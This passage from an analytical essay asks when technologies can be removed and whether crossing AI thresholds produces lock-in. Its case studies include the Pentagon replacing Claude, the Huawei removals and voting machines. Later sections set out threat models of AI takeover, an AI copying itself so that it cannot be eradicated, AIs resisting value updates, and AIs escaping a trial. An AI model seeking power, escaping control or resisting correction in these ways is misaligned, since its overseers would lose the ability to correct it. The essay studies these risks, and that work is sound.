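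The change was faster than the contractor had feared. On September 10, just after the six months had run out, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal appeals court upheld the ban two weeks later (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the military had finished replacing Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

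Both men had an interest in saying the change had gone well. Michael's department had ordered it, and Sankar credits Palantir's commercial growth to how easily its customers can switch models. In March, some military users had said Claude was better than the alternatives. In September, Michael said Maven's users liked the new versions of ChatGPT "a lot better".

Even if they are right, the Pentagon removed only Claude and still uses AI models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others. An example from Sankar suggests how hard it would be to give up AI altogether. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and with AI it takes one person four hours. If those people worked 40-hour weeks, the labour fell from 4,000 hours to four, so keeping the same pace without AI would take about a thousand times as many hours of planning. Planning fewer strikes would be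 easier, but a military at war might consider that too dangerous.

### Huawei equipment in phone networks

The United States and Britain have both spent years removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, which they consider a security risk.

A US law signed in 2020 set up a fund to help smaller phone companies replace equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Approved costs were $4.98 billion, but Congress provided only $1.9 billion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could at first allocate only about 39.5% of what the companies needed. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the rest.

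Most of the companies then had until May 8, 2026 to finish. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that by mid-June they had certified the work complete for 53 of 126 applications, or 42%. Most of the others got extensions. In the latest round of updates, about 35% of companies reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% weather problems, and 11% delays over permits or site access.

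Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government estimated that its restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years, according to Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure*. The minister responsible warned that a shorter timetable would make disruption to mobile networks more likely. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) describes notices to 35 operators, which also set a deadline of December 31, 2023 for removing Huawei from the network core, the central equipment that directs calls and data.

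BT missed that deadline, although ISPreview (2024) reports that over 99% of its core traffic was by then running on other equipment. The rest served older 2G and 3G phones, according to ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*. BT says its total bill was £500 million (City A.M., *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*). *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the work has taken longer than expected across the industry, and that one analyst thinks this is why London's 5G has fallen behind that of other British cities.

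Outsiders cannot easily check how complete the British removal is. In March 2026 someone asked Ofcom, the regulator, whether the four largest mobile operators had met each stage of the order. Ofcom replied that it did not have the answer, that the technology ministry would, and that future requests might be refused on national security grounds (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

In both countries, the obstacles were mostly money, parts and labour. Other manufacturers sold equipment that did the same job, and the industry already knew how to install and run it, so operators never had to learn to run a phone network without such equipment. The British timetable also let operators keep the old equipment working until its replacement was ready.

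### Paper ballots and nuclear power

The Netherlands gave up electronic voting completely in about two years. In 2006 about nine in ten Dutch voters used voting machines. That October, campaigners showed on television that someone with brief access to a machine could make it miscount. The government withdrew its approval of the machines in 2007 and decided in 2008 to go back to paper ballots and red pencils, which Dutch voters still use.

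In Germany, about two million people voted by machine in the 2005 federal election. The constitutional court ruled in March 2009 that this had been unlawful, because citizens without technical knowledge could not check how the machines recorded and counted their votes. At the next federal election, six months later, everyone voted on paper. The main drawbacks in both countries were slower counts and machines that councils could no longer use.

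Voting machines were unusually easy to remove. Counting paper ballots takes little training, and most Germans had never stopped voting on paper. Officials also had months between elections to prepare. A power grid or payments system runs continuously, so whoever replaces part of it has to keep the rest running.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is closer to that situation. A 2002 law provided for the gradual closure of the country's reactors. Another government extended their lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Germany had 17 reactors at the time, which had produced over a fifth of its electricity in 2010. It closed eight of them in 2011 and the last three in April 2023, 21 years after the original law.

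The government agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out also cost society billions a year, mostly because fossil-fuel power stations replaced much of the lost output and their pollution killed people. The removal was complete, and it would be hard to reverse because the owners have begun dismantling the reactors and many of the people who ran them have left.

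### Old systems that outlast their replacements

Some organisations have tried for decades to remove a technology and failed. The US tax service keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a 1960s system written partly in assembly language, which few people now learn. The service has been working on a replacement since about 2000 and was still using the old system in 2025. It can't stop collecting taxes while it switches, and any new system has to reproduce the effects of decades of tax law.

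Organisations also have good reason to fear a failed switch. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new system over one weekend. Up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. A bank that keeps its old system avoids that risk for another year, but its next attempt may be harder because more of the people who understand the system will have retired.

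The closure of Britain's analogue phone network is much further along. DSIT, the technology ministry, told Parliament that manufacturers no longer make spare parts, so engineers maintain networks with components from decommissioned equipment. The industry postponed the switch-off from the end of 2025 to January 31, 2027. Jackson (2026) reported in *Openreach Warn 1.5 million UK Analogue Phone Lines* that 1.5 million lines had still not moved to the digital network six months before the new date.

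Here the industry wants the change and the digital substitute works. One difficulty is that customers have connected alarms, lifts and other equipment to their phone lines, sometimes without knowing it. The government announced an agreement with the industry that aims to protect critical services during the switch (Hansard, *Mobile and Fixed Telecoms Modernisation Charters and Protocols*, 2026). Telecompaper's *UK Weekly* reports that the telecoms minister has since asked three phone companies to make sure the shutdown is safe.

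AI could be hard to remove from critical infrastructure because operators would first have to find it. A hospital might know which AI systems it has bought but not which ones its laboratory, its payroll company or the maker of its scanners relies on.

### When a technology fails without warning

An attack or a fault can disable a technology without warning. On December 23, 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The hackers had also damaged remote-control equipment, so the companies ran parts of the network manually for months.

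The Ukrainian companies could do this because their substations still had manual switches and they employed crews who knew how to operate them. A company that had saved money by removing the switches or cutting the crews would have had a much longer blackout.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Some hospitals went back to paper records and postponed operations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It had aircraft and crews, but the software that matched them could not keep up with so many changes, and staff could not match them by hand fast enough. Manual fallback worked for the 30 or so Ukrainian substations, but an airline that schedules thousands of flights a day had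 grown too large to rely on it.

AI services have also failed together, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did on September 3, 2026 (Schoon, 2026, *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*). The Slovenian computer magazine Monitor also lists Google's Gemini (*Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini*, 2026). By its timeline, Claude had problems from 3:23 to 6:16 p.m. local time and ChatGPT from 4:43 to 6:55, overlapping for about an hour and a half. Users in the United States filed over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT, according to *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026).

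Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. This is mildly reassuring about how much people depended on these services in 2026, but most office work can wait three hours, and many AI systems inside banks and hospitals do not run on public chatbots. The outage is more troubling for organisations that count on a second supplier if the first fails. The Pentagon now has several suppliers for a similar reason, although its classified networks are separate from the public services. Whether or not the faults had a common cause, the outage was a small example of the "correlated automation failure" that Christiano feared.

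### Whether people keep the skill

Some of the best evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

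Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the earlier rate had held, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the second period.

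The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect might be small. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patient's age and sex. But they did not randomly assign doctors to that exposure, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients might explain some of the fall. Three months is also too short to tell a lasting loss from a temporary change in habits. A doctor who is used to having a computer mark growths may pay less attention when it is off. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure "might" reduce detection.

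The researchers had expected experienced doctors to be less affected, The Hospitalist reports, yet the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. If other studies confirm this, an organisation could not rely on its best people to preserve a skill while they used AI every day. (Part of the pattern may be chance, since centres that happen to do unusually well in one period tend to do less well in the next.)

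Other evidence points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal" about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Both results could be right, because AI might teach doctors what to look for in one setting and make them less attentive in another. For now, it is reasonable to treat loss of skill from AI as a real possibility, though nobody knows how large the loss would be.

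Aviation has a longer history of automation. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, though they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. This is worrying for AI, which mostly takes over thinking. However, the study was small, and regulators require pilots, unlike most workers, to train regularly.

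No study appears to have tested whether retraining restores the detection rate of doctors who have come to rely on AI. A randomised trial by Michał Kamiński and colleagues, also in Poland and published in 2016, did find that training the heads of screening centres improved detection there. Training would probably also help doctors who had lost some skill, as long as someone who could find adenomas without AI was still available to teach them. If all of a hospital's doctors had trained with AI from the start, they would have to learn the skill for the first time, while treating patients who could get better care with the AI switched on.

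### What made removal possible

Having a working substitute mattered most in these cases. Dutch officials had paper, phone companies could buy from other manufacturers, and the Pentagon had rival AI models. The US tax service had nothing that could replace its old system, and still doesn't after more than two decades of work. Organisations are well placed today to replace one AI with another, but working without AI becomes a worse substitute over time. As organisations use AI to take on more work, as with the strike planning and the power lines, they commit to doing more than people could manage alone, even if everyone kept their skills.

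Workers' remaining skills mattered most in Ukraine, where crews had to take over within hours. Lost skills were rarely a problem in the planned removals, because the same people stayed in their jobs and used different equipment. Evidence from colonoscopy suggests that wide use of AI could weaken skills even among people who still do the work themselves, though a society could choose to pay for regular practice.

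Each successful removal also had an authority able to order it, whether a president, a parliament or a court. In the Pentagon's case, the order worked even though some staff preferred Claude and delayed complying. So far, AI seems to have weakened this authority less than the other conditions for removal. None of these authorities needed the technology to decide against it, and each had people who would carry out its decision. That would change if governments came to rely on AI for advice and enforcement, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

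Voting machines recorded and counted votes, but voters chose the government and still knew how to do so when the Dutch gave the machines up. None of these cases required rebuilding a profession, but a country that had left its lending or its power grid to AI for decades might have to do that as well as replace equipment.

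## Does an irreversible threshold settle the long-run future?

A world that could no longer stop AI from improving itself would have crossed an irreversible threshold, and so would a country that could no longer run its power grid without AI. Whether crossing either threshold also settles the long-run future depends on how many different futures remain likely.

### Four outcomes of self-improvement

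The start of recursive self-improvement doesn't determine its outcome. The process might stall, and if it doesn't, many actors, one, or nobody might end up controlling the results. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates several ideas that people often confuse. Feedback loops in AI research can peter out, progress can be fast without them, and fast progress need not leave one group far ahead.

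If self-improvement stalls, people keep the AI they have by then and the knowledge of how to build it, but who governs, and by what values, would still be open. Lock-in would remain possible if AI had already reached roughly human level, because the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe needs only AGI at that level. Even then, some institution would first have to become dominant and then use its AI to hold its values in place.

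If many actors control the technology, none can safely give it up alone. Whose values will prevail remains undecided until one actor defeats the rest, defences become strong enough for each to keep what it holds, or the actors bind themselves by treaty. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how two countries could have AGI enforce a treaty between them. Each would align all its military and police AIs with the treaty's terms and inspect the other's AIs to confirm that it had done the same. Both might want such a treaty because it could spare them a war. But a treaty about borders would fix only the borders, and the two societies could keep changing in every other way.

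If one actor controls the results, nobody else can undo its dominance, but the actor itself can. MacAskill accepts that even a global dictator might leave several futures open. He still expects lasting effects, because a dictator may well want to entrench his power and is less likely to reflect on his values if nobody can make him justify them. He thinks those effects would probably be especially bad, since people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. The single actor could also be an elected government or an alliance. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that whoever controls superintelligence might gradually turn into something like a world government. If so, rules written to manage a research project could determine who holds power long afterwards. Lock-in would still require the actor to make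 later change very unlikely, for example by building an army of AIs loyal to one set of values. A dominant democracy whose citizens could still vote out the government and amend the constitution would leave the future much more open.

If nobody controls the results, people may lose power to AI for good. But as Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, an argument that AIs will gain vast power does not show that humans will be disempowered. Carlsmith notes that an AI seeking power would face better defences than today's, other AIs that people still controlled, and perhaps rival AIs with different aims. If AIs did take over, the long-run future would be settled only if their values were also settled.

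### Four outcomes of dependence

Dependence on AI could turn out in similar ways. If it stops spreading when some industries can no longer work without AI but others still can, that settles little about the long run.

A society that depends completely on AI and has many suppliers to choose from cannot go back to human work, but it can change which AI it uses and what it tells the AI to do. Its values stay about as open to change as those of a society that depends on electricity. Lock-in would need something else, such as competition that pushed every society towards the same values.

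If everyone depends on one supplier, that supplier has a great deal of power because it can threaten to withdraw the service. But it would have to use that power to suppress rivals and critics for a very long time before the future was settled.

The remaining possibility is that AI-run institutions stop responding to anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents effective human influence as a number from 0 to 1. A low number measures influence at one time, so showing that the loss is permanent also requires explaining why people could never restore their influence.

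*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a more direct route from dependence to lock-in. It predicts that the AI systems that allocate resources will keep the values people gave them around 2026, and that by 2050 those systems will be working against people whose values have changed. On this account, dependence protects the old values because, once human institutions have lost enough of their capacity, anyone who wants to rebuild it has to compete with highly efficient AI for investment.

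The claim that AI systems would preserve old values assumes that nobody updates the systems. At present, developers replace their models often, and the Pentagon moved most of its classified work to different models in about six months. Old values would persist only if people had lost the authority or the technical ability to change them, or if the AIs resisted. Even then, a mismatch between the AIs' values and people's that lasted from 2026 to 2050 would be far too short to count as lock-in.

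### From threshold to lock-in as a chain of probabilities

The chance that self-improvement leads to lock-in by people can be written as a product of four conditional probabilities:

P(lock-in) = P(advance) × P(dominance, given advance) × P(intent, given both) × P(persistence, given all three)

"Advance" means AI reaches at least the level of AGI before the process stalls. "Dominance" means one actor, or a group acting together, gains control over everyone else. "Intent" means this actor tries to fix its values for the very long run, and "persistence" means those values then last for at least a million years.

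If the four links have illustrative probabilities of 70%, 40%, 50% and 30%, they multiply to about 4%. Persistence is the least likely link, so becoming certain that the values would persist would raise the total most, to 14%. Becoming certain that AI would advance would raise it only to 6%. With these figures, the dispute between Hanson and the defenders of lock-in over whether any institution can keep its values matters more than the dispute over whether self-improvement will stall.

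The calculation is correct only if each figure is conditional on the earlier links, which people can easily forget when they estimate the figures one at a time. The links probably share causes. MacAskill argues that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. It could also create dangers, such as easily made bioweapons, that give leaders a reason to build surveillance systems. If it greatly lengthened leaders' lives, it would also give them a selfish reason to hold on to power. On this account, more powerful AI makes every later link more likely.

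Suppose we are equally likely to be in a world where AI proves very powerful and every link is strong, or in one where every link is weak. The averages are the same as before.

| Link | Very powerful AI | Less powerful AI | Average | Given that the earlier links held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Dominance | 70% | 10% | 40% | 49% |
| Intent | 80% | 20% | 50% | 76% |
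| Persistence | 55% | 5% | 30% | 54% |
| All four | 28% | 0.05% | 4% (product of the averages) | 14% |

The chance of lock-in is now 14%, more than three times the earlier figure. Each link that holds is evidence of very powerful AI, which makes the next link more likely to hold. Persistence has a better than even chance once an actor is dominant and wants lock-in, so the main uncertainty is now whether an actor becomes dominant. Correlation can also make a link less likely to hold. If very powerful AI were harder to align, a dominant government might be less able to keep its AIs loyal, and persistence would be less likely in those worlds.

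Even if the chance of lock-in by this route were 14%, crossing the threshold would not itself be a lock-in event, because most of the likely futures would involve no lock-in by this route. If other routes, such as AI takeover and extinction, added 20 percentage points, the total would be 34%. But some of that risk would exist without self-improvement, since human-level AGI might be enough for lock-in. If the risk without self-improvement were 10%, crossing the threshold would add 24 points. That increase would be a strong reason for caution, but it would not settle the long-run future.

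Dependence on AI is probably less closely linked to dominance than self-improvement is. A lead in self-improvement might put one country far ahead, but many countries could come to depend on AI at the same time without any of them gaining control over the rest.

### When AI takes over

AI takeover is the hardest case to classify. If people irreversibly lost control of the world to AI, the loss would be of the most serious kind, but the AIs could still do many different things with the world.

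Carlsmith compares people's position after an AI takeover to that of chimpanzees today. No single person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees have very little power compared with humans. The comparison also shows how a takeover could give AIs power over humans without settling how the AIs organize themselves or what they value. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, but that has not determined whether humans live in empires or republics. If many AIs took over and went on competing or changing their minds, their values might be as unsettled as human values are now.

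If a single AI with stable goals took over, its values would be locked in too. This would be true even if people had no idea what those values were, because the imaginary observer in the probabilistic definition could foresee what the AI would do.

MacAskill describes a wide range of things such an AI might want. It might fill the universe with paperclips, torture simulations of its enemies, or build a civilisation that flourished in its own alien way. If it cared about people a little, it might take over without violence and leave them a self-governing society on Earth while it used the resources of other stars. He considers this range of outcomes a reason to give AIs good values as well as to keep them under control, because their values would still matter if control failed.

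People disagree about whether to expect good values from whoever takes over. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that developers can avoid rewarding an AI for immoral behaviour during training, and can monitor its actions and even its thinking, much more easily than anyone can with a human. A person who seized the world would also probably be morally worse than the average person. But an AI takeover would be evidence that the training had failed, and an AI is more likely than a person to have values so alien that it would do nothing worthwhile.

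MacAskill's reply to the wash-out objection applies here too, since calling an AI takeover bad for the long run requires a judgement about value. He suspects that most readers would judge an AI civilisation worse than a human one, but he sees no strong reason why someone could be justified in making that judgement while refusing to judge between American and Chinese dominance. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, similarly says that AI replacing humans need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the AIs are intelligent and sentient. Even non-sentient AIs might create many other beings with good lives.

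The natural reply is that humanity's own prospects are still settled, because a flourishing AI civilisation would not give people back the ability to decide how they live. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) says that people who mourn an extinct species mean both that the loss is large and that nothing offered in exchange would be like the species. Someone might regard human self-government in the same way.

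The two sides are talking about different features of the future. A permanent AI takeover locks in who rules, but it may or may not lock in how good the future is. Someone who cares about human self-government can call the takeover a disaster without knowing what the AIs would want, while someone who cares mainly about total value needs to know that first.

Nobody could be sure at the time that a takeover was permanent, as Greaves points out about a totalitarian regime that uses AI to take over the world. But if lock-in is defined in terms of probability, a takeover counts as lock-in if recovery is very unlikely.

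### Model weights, space and extinction

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Carlsmith notes that an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might similarly be "quite difficult to eradicate". Publishing weights is irreversible, but it probably has a modest effect on the very long run, because better models soon replace the published one. It prevents a future in which only a few people have AI that capable, but it doesn't determine how everyone else uses it. To cause lock-in, it would have to lead to something worse, such as a weapon that killed everyone.

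Settling space could have much longer-lasting effects if, as MacAskill thinks possible, nobody can capture a defended star system. He points out that a "finders keepers" rule would favour the most powerful groups of the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Later trade could change the distribution, but the starting shares would still have a large influence.

Launching a probe at close to the speed of light is irreversible, since no later craft could realistically catch it and bring it back. But the probes in MacAskill's example would build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions, so the people who sent them could change their minds about what to do with a star system long after the launch. Settlement might therefore lock in who owns the stars while the owners' values could still change.

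Human extinction is irreversible for humans, but another civilisation might replace them. MacAskill roughly estimates a 25% chance that neither another species on Earth nor aliens would do so. He says that if the replacements would on average be as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears. Greaves adds that the date and manner of extinction matter. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so she considers only premature extinction a catastrophe. Humans evolving into another species would not in itself concern her.

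The table applies both tests to each threshold.

| Threshold | Can people restore the earlier state? | Does it settle the long-run future by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement stalls | Not fully, because they still know the methods | No |
| Many actors control the results | Only by acting together | No |
| One actor controls the results | That actor can, but nobody else | Only if the actor is very unlikely ever to allow change |
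| AI takes over | Probably not | It may settle who rules, but not necessarily what they value |
| Society depends on AI | Partly, over decades | No |
| A developer publishes model weights | No | No |
| People settle other star systems | Probably not | It may settle who owns them |
| Humans die out | No | It settles humanity's future, but perhaps not that of this part of the cosmos |

### The value of keeping a choice open

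A government can have good reason to avoid an irreversible step even if the step is unlikely to cause lock-in. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry introduced the idea that a choice has extra value if it lets people decide later, when they know more. Economists call this value "option value" or "quasi-option value", though some use the two terms for slightly different things. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that a country could clear for farming. If the country leaves the forest standing, it can still choose later whether to clear or preserve it, but it loses that choice once it clears the forest.

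The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to hand its payments system to AI, if it could never take the system back. In this invented example, AI would save $10 billion over the first ten years, then have a 60% chance of bringing a further $100 billion in benefits and a 40% chance of causing $120 billion in harm. Researchers will find out which outcome to expect within the ten years.

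| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Hand over now | 10 + (60% × 100) − (40% × 120) = $22 billion |
| Never hand over | 0 |
| Wait ten years, then decide | 60% × 100 = $60 billion |

An official who compared only the first two choices would hand the system over. But waiting is worth much more, because the government would then go ahead only if the news was good. The option value is $38 billion, the difference between the value of waiting and that of the best choice without waiting.

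This result requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the government could undo a bad outcome for $5 billion, handing over now would be worth $68 billion and waiting would be a mistake. If researchers learned nothing in ten years, the government would face the same odds later and would have missed the first $10 billion of savings, so waiting would be worth only $12 billion.

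Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the forest. This is often untrue of AI, because people learn how a system behaves in a bank or hospital by using it there. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, therefore treats a small trial as a third choice. A firm learns about its own work from a trial and can still make the larger decision later, whereas waiting builds no ability inside the firm. If only use could reveal whether the payments AI was safe, and a trial in one city cost $3 billion, the trial would be worth $57 billion.

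*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from earlier research that a series of decisions is a real option only if the possible loss is bounded and the decision-maker has a credible right to decide later. A trial of payments software in one city could meet both conditions, but a trial of self-improving AI might meet neither if the AI could escape or if the trial led rivals to start their own.

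### When waiting is also irreversible

Irreversibility alone is a poor guide to how much people should pay to avoid something. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but calls for no special precautions. He also observes that every delay is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can get the time back. More importantly, serious irreversible losses can lie on both sides of a decision. Cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own, and nobody can recover the money spent on the change. Sunstein describes such problems as involving "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". He still thinks the losses from waiting justify the cost of acting on climate change.

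Delaying AI could also cause permanent losses. If advanced AI would cure a fatal disease, the people who die of it during a ten-year delay never benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and thinks AI could kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

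Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers the interests of people who already exist. This is a reasonable way to ask what they should want for themselves, but it leaves out most of the harm from lock-in, which would fall on people not yet born. Someone who gives those people much weight would accept far less risk to speed up AI development.

Waiting can also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the risk of advancing to a stronger model from the risk of running the models that already exist. A pause in development temporarily stops only the first. Gan's main scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and gives full-speed development a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control.

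The value of waiting depends on what safety researchers learn in the meantime. Suppose developers pause for a year while existing models carry a 1% risk each month. If researchers learn nothing useful, the total risk rises to about 78%. If they learn enough to halve all the later risk, it falls to about 56%.

Gan also considers a policy in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the original pace. Because computing power keeps growing, the company can later match that pace with a smaller share and spend the rest on safety. In one version, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. This requires safety research to be productive enough, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive it is.

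### Commitments that expire

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, hopes for a society with very little existential risk in which many different futures are still possible. Reducing that risk means ruling some futures out, but he thinks people do not yet know enough to decide certain questions for good, such as what rights AIs should have or how to share out resources in space. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he proposes that major new laws and institutions expire after a fixed period unless people vote to renew them.

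Thomas Jefferson had a similar idea, writing to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". MacAskill's more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

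He suggests 20 years as a possible term, or a limit based on how much computation has taken place. The computation limit could matter if AI greatly speeds up events. If AIs can do a century of research in a year, a law that lasts 20 calendar years might outlast the conditions it was written for.

An expiry date works only if people are free to let the law lapse. Leaders who used each term to make their position more secure in the next, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", could renew a temporary arrangement forever. An expiry date also does not undo what people have done under the law. If a ten-year permit to publish model weights expired, copies of the weights already published would remain.

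Expiry dates suit permissions and powers better than bans on irreversible acts. If an agreement giving one country control of an AGI project lapsed, the parties would have to renegotiate. If a ban on claiming other star systems lapsed because governments could not agree on a renewal, a company could launch its probes the next day. Such a ban would keep more options open if it continued until governments voted to end it.
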